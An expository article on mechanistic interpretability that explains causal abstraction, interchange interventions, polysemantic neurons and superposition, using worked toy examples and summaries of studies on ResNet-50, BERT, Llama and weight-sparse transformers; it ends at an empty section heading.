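# Polysemantic Neurons and the Use of Causal Abstraction to Divide Neural Networks into Modular Parts

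## Neurons, attention heads and interventions: the background

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Researchers use it to test explanations of how a neural network works. They write a short algorithm, pair its variables with parts of the network, and check whether changing those parts has the effects the algorithm predicts. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow.

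A neural network computes its output from its input through layers of simple arithmetic. Training, not a programmer, sets the constants in that arithmetic, which are called weights. Anyone who has the weights can list every operation, so researchers already have all the low-level causal facts, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. But a list of billions of multiplications doesn't help a person understand the network. An explanation needs fewer and larger parts, and researchers have to choose how to divide the network into them. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) survey the candidates, which range from single neurons and attention heads to whole layers and to directions that cut across many neurons. Single neurons, the most obvious candidate, are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning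 that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the experiments on language concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token position. The list for a given input at a given place in the network is called an activation vector. At the start of the network, the vector depends only on the token itself, and each later layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers influence one another only through what they read from it and add to it. Its width ranges from a few hundred numbers in small models to tens of thousands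 in large ones.

A layer has two kinds of components, one of which is the attention head, which moves information between positions. A head multiplies the stream vector at each position by a matrix to get a "value" vector, then mixes the value vectors according to a set of attention weights. If the weights for the current position are 0.9 on one position and 0.1 on another, the mixture is 0.9 times the first value vector plus 0.1 times the second. The head multiplies this mixture by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The head computes the attention weights from the stream, so they depend on the input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that in a language model that generates text, a head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and one can treat each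 as a separate part with its own weights because the layer's attention output is the sum of their outputs.

The rest of the layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. It computes a new list of numbers, typically four times as long as the residual stream. Each entry is a weighted sum of the stream's numbers, passed through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). The MLP then adds weighted combinations of these entries back into the stream.

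A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations, and for a given input it holds a single number. Mueller and colleagues use the word for the outputs of both layers and their components. Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so the coordinates have a role in the computation. But the residual stream has no such preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to be meaningful.

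Neurons and attention heads are parts of a network's architecture, so one can count them by looking at its design. Features are the properties of the input that the network represents, and finding them takes experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls features "hypotheses about variables used by the model".

### The network as a causal model

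A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. In a small example from Geiger and colleagues, X is a digit from 0 to 9, and Y is true exactly when X is greater than 5.

A hard intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value by replacing its mechanism with a constant. If X is 3 and someone sets Y to true, X remains 3, and Y stays true whatever value X takes. Setting X to 7 also makes Y true, but through Y's own mechanism. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies the interventionist view of causation to neural networks. On this view, X directly causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y while all other variables stay fixed, and intervening on Y does not change X. This asymmetry distinguishes causation from mere correlation,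 which is symmetric.

A neural network fits the definition of a causal model. Its variables are the input numbers, the neurons and the outputs. A neuron's mechanism is the arithmetic that computes its value from earlier values. A single run of the network on an input, called a forward pass, gives every variable its value. One can also group variables and treat, for example, the whole output vector of an attention head as one variable. The network itself is the low-level model. The high-level model is a much smaller causal model, an algorithm proposed as a description of the network.

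In a neural network, a researcher can read every variable exactly, set any of them to any value, and run the same input again as often as needed. Scientists have less access to most other systems they describe with causal models. Neuroscientists can stimulate regions of the brain, silence cells with light or block receptors with drugs, but they record from only a small fraction of the cells involved. Economists can seldom intervene at all. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, and conclude that claims about the structure of networks can be put to the strictest experimental tests. Researchers still need some other way to decide which variables are worth testing.

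### Ablation and interchange

Ablation is the crudest useful intervention. A researcher removes the information that a part of the network carries and observes how the output changes, as in a lesion study in neuroscience. The researcher can set the part's activation to zero, add random noise to it, or replace it with its value on another input or its average over many inputs. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of how vision-language models process diagrams, used the average on the grounds that it preserves a layer's general statistics while removing whatever is specific to one image. If performance drops after an ablation, the output depended on the part. However, Geiger and colleagues stress that ablation gives evidence about whether a network uses a concept but doesn't show how the network uses it.

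An interchange intervention is more informative. It needs two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the value of a chosen part, then runs it on the base with that part fixed at the recorded value, while everything downstream computes as usual. The illustration in Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, is an algorithm that adds three numbers x, y and z in two steps. It first computes S = x + y, then outputs S + z:

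- Base (1, 2, 3), left alone: S = 3, and the output is 3 + 3 = 6.
- Base (1, 2, 3), with S taken from the source (4, 5, 6): S = 9, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

The number 12 is not the right answer to either input, since the source gives 15. So if a network trained to add three numbers also returns 12 when someone swaps in the corresponding part from the source run, that is quite specific evidence that the part carries x + y and the rest of the network adds z to it. An ablation that sets S to zero makes the algorithm output 3, which shows that the output depends on S but gives very little information about what S stands for. A full test repeats the swap over many pairs of inputs for a given assignment of parts, which matches the algorithm's variables to places in the network.

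The same operation works on language models. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it in three forward passes. In the first two, the model completes the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and the base prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third pass runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one token position with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", replacing that activation was enough to cause the change. If the answer stays "Rome", researchers usually conclude that the relevant information lies elsewhere. This inference is weaker than the first, because the same information may also reach the output by another route.

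Researchers use the names for these interventions inconsistently. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching. Geiger and colleagues prefer to use "activation patching" for any intervention on a network's hidden vectors, and "interchange intervention" only for the operation with base and source inputs.

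Interchange interventions take a part's new value from a real run mainly because arbitrary values can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it ordinarily works. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions with values that arise in the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different patching techniques can lead to different conclusions about the same model, and gives tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting an input produce abnormal behaviour. Its experiments covered models of up to six billion parameters. Interchange interventions reduce the problem of unnatural states but do not remove it, because combining a part from one run with the rest of another may create a state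 the network has never produced.

### Why reading is not enough

Interventions are laborious, and probing is an easier way to look for information in a network. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from an activation vector. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains that information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

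Geiger and colleagues use a small network to show that a probe can recover a value from a neuron even when the output does not depend on that neuron. The network takes three numbers, x, y and z, and has three hidden neurons. Neuron A computes x + y, neuron B computes x + y + z, and neuron C copies z. The output has a weight of 1 on B and weights of 0 on A and C. On the input (1, 2, 3), the neurons hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Suppose we hypothesize that the network adds in two steps and stores the intermediate sum in A. The network's answers are correct on every input, as the hypothesis predicts. A probe on A recovers x + y perfectly, and a probe on C recovers z. But an intervention shows that the hypothesis is false. If we replace A's value with 9, its value on the source input (4, 5, 6), the output is still 6, whereas the two-step algorithm would give 12. Probing could not have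 exposed the error, because A does contain the sum.

Something similar happens in networks that were not built as illustrations. The same authors trained BERT, a transformer language model, to judge the logical relation between two sentences, such as whether one follows from the other, and it was right on about 88% of test examples from a difficult dataset. They then looked for one intermediate result, the relation between the two sentences' object phrases. Probes found it at nearly every location they examined, and correcting for what a probe can learn even from random labels did not change this qualitatively. Interchange interventions found only a small number of locations where the information had the causal role that the proposed algorithm gave it, and probes alone would not have singled these out.

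Researchers can combine probing with intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find the direction in activation space along which a feature is decodable. They then removed that direction and measured how far the model's performance fell, to test whether the model used the feature. The distinction between decodable information and information the model uses has become pressing in work on whether language models plan ahead. A probe may predict a later event in a story from a model's current activations, but *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cautions that the decodable information may simply be useful for the current prediction.

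### Where causal abstraction came from

The theory of causal abstraction began outside AI, with the general problem of describing one system at two levels of detail. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but raising it increased the disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, so two diets can raise it by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. No consistent causal model can therefore have total cholesterol as its variable. The paper defines an *exact transformation* to rule out such cases. Intervening in the detailed model and translating the outcome into the simple model's terms must give the same result as translating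 the intervention into those terms and running the simple model.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, thought this definition too permissive because it lets one choose the translation of interventions separately from the translation of states, and a convenient choice can mask real differences between the models. They proposed a series of stricter notions that ends in *constructive abstraction*, where each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables and no two groups overlap. Whether such a grouping works depends on which interventions one considers. Suppose 99 voters are divided into three blocs of 33, and the members of each bloc respond alike to campaign advertisements. A model with only the three bloc totals and the winner can predict the effect of running an advertisement, but it has no clear counterpart to changing one particular voter's mind.

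In 2021 Geiger and colleagues applied constructive abstraction to neural networks, with groups of neurons in place of voters and interchange interventions as the experimental test. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a parallel line of work that started from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. Vig and colleagues used it in 2020 to trace gender bias through the layers of a transformer, and activation patching builds on the same logic. The general theory that Geiger and colleagues published in 2025 treats mediation analysis as a special case of causal abstraction. It also drops the requirement that variables correspond to non-overlapping groups of neurons, because such groups cannot isolate a concept spread over neurons that other concepts share. Instead, the theory allows a change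 of coordinates before looking for separate variables. More recently, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, examine where an explanation holds as well as how often, by sorting inputs into those on which a proposed algorithm describes the network well and those on which it does not.

Zhang's short survey, *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), presents causal abstraction as a way to decompose networks into modular, interpretable components, such as groups of neurons and attention heads. This goes slightly further than the theory itself, which states the conditions a set of variables must meet to count as separate parts. Geiger and colleagues explicitly remain agnostic about which units will turn out to be the right ones.

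## Polysemantic neurons: what they are and why they hinder explanation

A polysemantic neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron represents only one. If every neuron were monosemantic, dividing a network into parts would be easy, because researchers could look up the neuron for each variable of a proposed algorithm and test it with an interchange intervention. Some neurons are close to monosemantic. In a history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how people who inspected recurrent language networks by hand around 2015 found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. They also describe how Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed in 1986 that a network can distribute one concept over many units, so that each unit may help represent several concepts.

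### Cases from an image classifier

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) looked for polysemantic neurons among the 2,048 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. For each neuron, they collected the 100 test images that activated it most and cropped each image to the region responsible. They turned the crops into vectors using CLIP, a separate model that places similar images close together. They then sorted each neuron's crops into two clusters and compared the distances between the clusters with the distances inside them. A large difference suggests that the neuron responds to two distinct kinds of image.

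Neuron 1929 responded to lipstick and boars, neuron 1381 to printed letters and orcas, and neuron 915 to badgers and the ketchup and mustard in a hot dog. Other neurons responded to a single clear subject, such as chains (neuron 1) or the seashore (neuron 160). A few hundred neurons in the layer were clearly polysemantic, and Dreyer and colleagues judged most of the rest to be fairly monosemantic. They also described three of five randomly drawn neurons as polysemantic. Five neurons are too few to settle the proportion, but the gap between the two figures shows how much the count depends on the threshold for calling a neuron polysemantic.

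### Different reasons for a mixed response

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in a neuron, and superposition is one possible explanation for it, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so it cannot give each feature its own axis. A neuron can also respond to a mix of features when the layer has enough dimensions for all of them.

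A neuron may be polysemantic simply because the features lie off the neuron axes. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give an example with three neurons and three concepts. In one version of the network, "noun" is (1, 0, 0), "singular" is (0, 1, 0) and "animal" is (0, 0, 1), so each neuron has one meaning. In another version, the same concepts are (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1), so the first neuron takes a nonzero value for all three. If no nonlinear function acts on these neurons, one can adjust the surrounding weights so that both versions behave identically. There are only three features in three dimensions, so a change of coordinates recovers them perfectly. With superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so no change of coordinates can give every feature its own axis.

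A network may also encode features non-linearly. For instance, an activation might stand for one thing at low strength and another at high strength, and then no rotation of the layer would separate the two. Geiger and colleagues cite a real case in which linear methods do not recover the features, the "onion" representations that Csordás and colleagues found in simple recurrent networks in 2024.

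Finally, the neuron may represent a single broad concept that people mistake for several. ResNet-50's neuron 271 responds to toy windmills and to dogs' ears, which CLIP places far apart, but Dreyer and colleagues think it detects triangular shapes. Neuron 1506 is less clear because descriptions of it differ. Solinsky and Pakhomov list its subjects as clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, which seem unrelated. Dreyer and colleagues had described its images as white spots on dark circular objects or on bird wings, which sounds like one visual pattern in two settings.

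One way past such disagreements over labels is to look at how the network computes the response. Dreyer and colleagues estimated how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to the activation by multiplying the lower neuron's activation by the rate at which the higher neuron's activation changes with it. If a neuron has two meanings, they expected its images to fall into two groups with different contributors. Lipstick and boars did separate this way. For abstract features like the triangles, however, images that were very different by CLIP's measure could have similar contributors. When the goal is to explain what a network does, it is better to group images by how the network processes them than by how similar they are to a person or by CLIP's measure.

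### Why neurons come to share meanings

One proposed cause of polysemanticity is that nothing pushes features to line up with individual neurons. This is clearest in the residual stream, which has no preferred axes. The neurons inside an MLP do provide preferred axes, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They argue that asking whether a neuron is interpretable only makes sense when its layer has a privileged basis. Such a basis encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

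Another cause is that a network may have more features to represent than neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in the extra features by using directions that are almost at right angles, because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many of these. The features then interfere, meaning that each active feature looks like a slight activation of others. This interference causes little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two interfering features then seldom occur together.

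Elhage and colleagues tested the idea of superposition on small networks trained to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present on most inputs, the networks gave the most important features separate dimensions and dropped the others. When the features were sparse, the networks kept more of them by storing them in directions that were not perpendicular, which caused interference between features. A purely linear network never did this, because it had no nonlinear function to filter out the interference. The experiments show that superposition can arise in trained networks, though Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far the results generalize to real networks.

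Polysemantic neurons could also arise by chance during training, even in a layer with more than enough neurons. Training starts from random weights, so a neuron may begin with a slight response to two unrelated features. If later layers can use other neurons to tell the two features apart, training puts little pressure on the neuron to lose either response and may strengthen both. A wider layer would relieve a shortage of neurons but would not necessarily undo such accidents. The causes can also act together, and a mixed response alone is not enough to identify which of them produced it.

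### Three features in two neurons

A network with two neurons is enough to see how superposition works. Suppose it has to store three equally important and equally sparse features, A, B and C. In this case, as Elhage and colleagues explain, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the features' directions 120 degrees apart:

- A is (1, 0).
- B is (−0.5, 0.87).
- C is (−0.5, −0.87).

If several features are present, the network adds their vectors. To read a feature back, it multiplies the two neurons' values by the corresponding coordinates of that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero. When only A is present, the reading of A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The reading of B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes zero, and the same happens with C. The table gives the results for every combination of features, each either absent or present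 at strength 1.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it is the only one present. When two equally strong features are present, it reads both at half strength, and when all three are present at equal strength, they cancel out and the output is the same as for an empty input. In general, each reading equals the feature's own strength minus half the combined strength of the other two, or zero if that is negative. A strong feature can therefore hide a weak one. If A has strength 1, B has strength 0.2 and the third feature is absent,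 the reading of B is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which becomes zero.

Someone who examines one neuron at a time has less information than the network uses. Neuron 1 is at −0.5 for both B and C. Neuron 2 is at 0 when A is present, when B and C are present together, when all three are present, and when none is. Neither neuron has a value that identifies B, but the network easily detects B because it uses both neurons.

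Whether the triangle is worthwhile depends on how sparse the features are. Suppose each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together on only 0.7% of inputs. If we measure error as the sum of squared differences between the readings and the true strengths, the triangle has an average error of about 0.004. Giving A and B a neuron each and always guessing 0.05 for C has an average error of about 0.048, roughly twelve times as large. But if each feature is present on half of all inputs, features often occur together. The triangle's error then rises to 0.56, compared with 0.25 for storing only A and B and always guessing 0.5 for C.

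Elhage and colleagues also measure how much of a dimension each feature gets by dividing the squared length of its direction by the sum of all the features' squared overlaps with that direction. Here, each feature gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension. Five features in two dimensions form a pentagon, where neighboring directions overlap by about 0.31. A single active feature then produces small positive readings for its neighbors, which the network can suppress by subtracting a constant from every reading.

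### The argument against single neurons as units

Geiger and colleagues conclude from the existence of polysemantic neurons that individual neurons are "insufficient as units of analysis". Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.
2. The usual way to label a neuron, which is to look at the inputs that activate it most, tends to hide this.
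3. Setting such a neuron to a new value disturbs several concepts at once.
4. An explanation that treats each neuron as one meaningful variable is therefore likely to mislead.

The ResNet-50 cases are evidence that a minority of neurons in one layer respond to several concepts. For language models, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) uses a pipeline of language-model agents that tries to find all of a neuron's meanings instead of giving it one label. The first agent reads the texts that activate a neuron most and drafts an explanation that includes every plausible pattern. Another agent breaks the draft into single conditions, and a clustering step merges the duplicates. A last agent rewrites the explanation for each cluster, guided by a score for how well it predicts the neuron's activations. The scores improve little after about five rounds.

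Liu and colleagues examined four layers in each of three models. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B, and 2.3 to 2.4 in Qwen3 4B. The rewriting raised the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. These gains do not validate the concept counts, because the main comparison is with the same pipeline without rewriting, which uses the same clusters. The first agent's instruction to keep every plausible pattern may also inflate the counts. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that one short label is normally enough. It is safe to say that many neurons are polysemantic, but an exact share is meaningful only for a specific network, layer and method.

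The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can hide the fact that it is polysemantic, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four collections and, for each neuron they studied, listed the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and those from novels were about characters taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had used only one collection would have given the neuron a convincing but wrong label.

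Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 randomly chosen neurons, compared with 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. But the patterns changed with the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the collections, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another even if the direction has no meaning. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

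The evidence against neurons in particular is weaker than it first appears. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the final layer's output vector for a marker that BERT places at the start of each text, not the units inside an MLP, whose axes are privileged. The illusion was just as common for random directions in the same space, where annotators found patterns for 27 of 33. The experiment therefore shows a flaw in the labelling method, which affects any direction labelled that way.

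Some of the patterns were real. The team divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed the same trend in all four collections, but that is far more than would be expected by chance.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its approach may avoid the illusion because it studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently across contexts, and draws examples from many kinds of text. It concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. Mixed data help with this problem, but they do not show what a neuron does at moderate activations. The ResNet-50 study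 has the same limitation because it used each neuron's top 100 images, so it may have missed further meanings.

**Does setting a polysemantic neuron disturb several concepts?** In the triangle network it does. Take an input with only B as the base and an input with only A as the source:

- If neuron 1 takes its value from the source, the neurons hold (1, 0.87). The reading of A rises to 1, and the reading of B falls from 1 to 0.25.
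- If neuron 2 takes its value from the source, the neurons hold (−0.5, 0). The readings of B and C are now both 0.25, although C was present in neither input.

The second swap is more worrying because a researcher who saw C appear might conclude that neuron 2 carries information about C in the source, when the intervention created C. Such side effects are certain in this small network because both neurons help represent B. In a large network, a feature may be spread over so many neurons that changing one has little effect, or a neuron's second meaning may be irrelevant to the task. Researchers should therefore measure the damage from a single swap in each case, using inputs that also cover the neuron's other meanings.

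Explanations by neurons mislead if each neuron gets one label and the explanation is supposed to hold for all inputs. Giving each neuron several labels, as Liu and colleagues do, describes its behavior more accurately but doesn't produce separate variables. In the triangle network, for example, "high for A, low for B or C" correctly describes neuron 1, but an intervention on that neuron still affects all three.

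Dreyer and colleagues split a polysemantic neuron into "virtual" neurons, one for each group of contributors from the layer below. For a new image, they compute the contributions and assign the activation to the closest group. A researcher can then tell whether the neuron is responding to lipstick or to a boar. But the next layer still receives a single number from that neuron, so setting this number sets it for both virtual neurons.

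A group of neurons may still represent a concept cleanly even if each neuron in it is polysemantic, as the two neurons of the triangle network do for any feature that occurs alone. A polysemantic neuron may also show only one of its meanings on a restricted set of inputs.

### Compact circuits made of neurons

Recent work suggests that neurons are more useful than their reputation implies. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behavior. In one task, subject-verb agreement, the model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and has to prefer "have" to "has". The score is the difference between the model's outputs for the two verb forms.

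They estimated each neuron's contribution from pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent". For each pair, they multiplied the change in the neuron's activation by the score's sensitivity to small changes in that activation, computed in a copy of the model that replaces its nonlinear steps with linear ones. They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs in the original model, with every neuron outside the circuit fixed at its average activation.

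The first measure of success is the share of the score that the circuit preserves. If the full model scores 4, the model with all neurons averaged scores 0, and the circuit alone scores 3.8, the share is 0.95. Arora and colleagues call this faithfulness, although it concerns only the output. The second measure is the share that remains when the circuit's neurons are averaged and the others are left alone, which should be close to 0. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough to come close to the ideal on both measures. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons.

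These circuits, made of MLP neurons, were about as small as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries that many researchers had adopted because they thought neurons unsuitable. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the MLP's output vector, in which the final matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits made of coordinates of that vector were about 100 times as large as circuits made of neurons. This supports the idea that a privileged basis matters, because the same MLP yields much smaller circuits in the coordinates on which the nonlinear function acts.

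In a second study, the model answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, an automatic search found 257 influential neurons. The team then hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they multiplied a group's activations by a chosen factor, the model's top answer changed as expected for every group except "state", where it stayed the same. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

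These results rule out the strong claim that the neuron basis is useless for tracing a model's computation, but they do not show that the neurons are monosemantic. The agreement sentences follow four templates and the questions follow one, so any other meanings a neuron has would not have shown up. The experiments also measured each intervention's effect only on the task, not on unrelated text, where disturbances to other concepts would appear. The 23 neurons were selected for their clear descriptions, and even these don't always match their groups neatly. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds primarily to words ending in "un".

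Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for principled ways to cluster the neurons. In their case study, the explanation already uses groups of neurons, such as "Texas", rather than individual neurons.

### Training networks to have cleaner neurons

Another approach is to train a network so that its neurons have less opportunity to share meanings. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels (coordinates) of the residual stream, which discouraged the network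 from spreading a concept over many channels.

The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since removing only them severely harmed performance.

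The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full, with 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The circuit is almost an algorithm with two variables, whether there is a quotation mark and which kind it is, each represented by its own neuron.

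Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict where the model would make mistakes. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens to estimate how deeply the list is nested, so they reasoned that extra tokens should dilute the average and cause mistakes on long lists. The full model made these mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence for an explanation than a good fit to the examples that suggested it.

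Even in these models, only some nodes in the quotation circuit were monosemantic across the whole range of training text. Greater sparsity also makes a model of a given size less capable, and the team had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Their experiment still establishes that the amount of polysemanticity depends on how one trains a network and is not a fixed property of neural computation.

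For dense models already in use, Gao and colleagues report preliminary results with "bridges", learned maps that translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse one trained to imitate it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights in a weight-sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an interpretable role, far more than in the dense models, where a single weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways.

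## What makes parts of a network separate

In the triangle network, three features share two neurons, and changing either neuron alters the readings of several features. A researcher can set one neuron to any value without changing the other, so the neurons are separate in a way that the features are not. Geiger and colleagues define this separateness exactly. They count parts as separate if interventions carried out one after another combine in the same way as settings of separate variables. A set of interventions with this property is an intervention algebra.

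### Two laws for combining interventions

Hard interventions, which fix variables at chosen values, obey two laws:

- Settings of different variables commute. Setting X to 3 and then Y to 7 has the same result as setting Y to 7 and then X to 3.
- A later setting of a variable cancels an earlier one. Setting X to 3 and then to 5 has the same result as setting it to 5.

Variables can commute in this sense even if one causes the other. In the model where Y is true exactly when X is greater than 5, setting X to 3 and Y to true gives the same result in either order, because fixing Y removes the mechanism through which X would have affected it.

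The laws can also hold for parts of a single variable, as Geiger and colleagues show with the digits of an integer. If the number is 3471, setting the tens digit to 9 and then the hundreds digit to 0 gives 3091, and so does the reverse order. Setting the tens digit to 9 and then to 2 gives 3421, the same as setting it directly to 2. The digits therefore behave like separate variables with values from 0 to 9, although the causal model has only one variable, the whole number.

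Flipping a bit, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, breaks the law that a later operation on a part overrides an earlier one on the same part. If flips obeyed this law, flipping a bit twice would have the same result as flipping it once, but the second flip restores the original value. Flips of two different bits do commute, so an operation can obey the law that operations on different parts commute and still break the first law.

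### Interventions that build on the old mechanism

Changing one digit is not a hard intervention on the number, because a hard intervention would replace all the digits. Geiger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention, which one can illustrate with the same X and Y:

- A hard intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant, such as "Y is true".
- A soft intervention replaces it with another function, such as "Y is true when X is at most 5".
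- An interventional builds a new mechanism from the old one, such as "Y is the opposite of what it would have been".

In this model, the soft intervention and the interventional have the same effect when applied once. Applying the soft intervention a second time changes nothing, so Y is still true when X is at most 5, but applying the interventional a second time makes Y true again when X is greater than 5.

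Researchers need interventionals to study features that share neurons, because an interventional can change part of what a neuron holds and keep the rest. But the definition covers every function that maps a causal model to a causal model with the same variables, so a given interventional may not correspond to a change in one natural part of the network. The two laws narrow the choice to sets of interventionals that work like settings of separate parts.

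Theorem 20 in the paper shows that the two laws fully describe how settings of variables combine. When a collection of operations is sorted into kinds, and two sequences of operations count as equal exactly when the laws turn one into the other, the result is always an intervention algebra. Each kind of operation acts as a variable, and each operation of that kind acts as one of its values. The proof simplifies a sequence by deleting every operation that a later one of the same kind cancels, then sorting the rest into a fixed order. For example, "A to 1, B to 2, A to 3" becomes "A to 3, B to 2". The simplified list has at most one value per variable, so it is a hard intervention. Different lists must also count as different operations, a condition that matters later for superposition.

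Theorem 21 extends the result to soft interventions on single variables. Replacing a variable's mechanism cancels any earlier replacement of it, and replacements for different variables commute. One can therefore treat each mechanism as a variable whose possible values are functions.

### Neurons, attention heads and orthogonal directions

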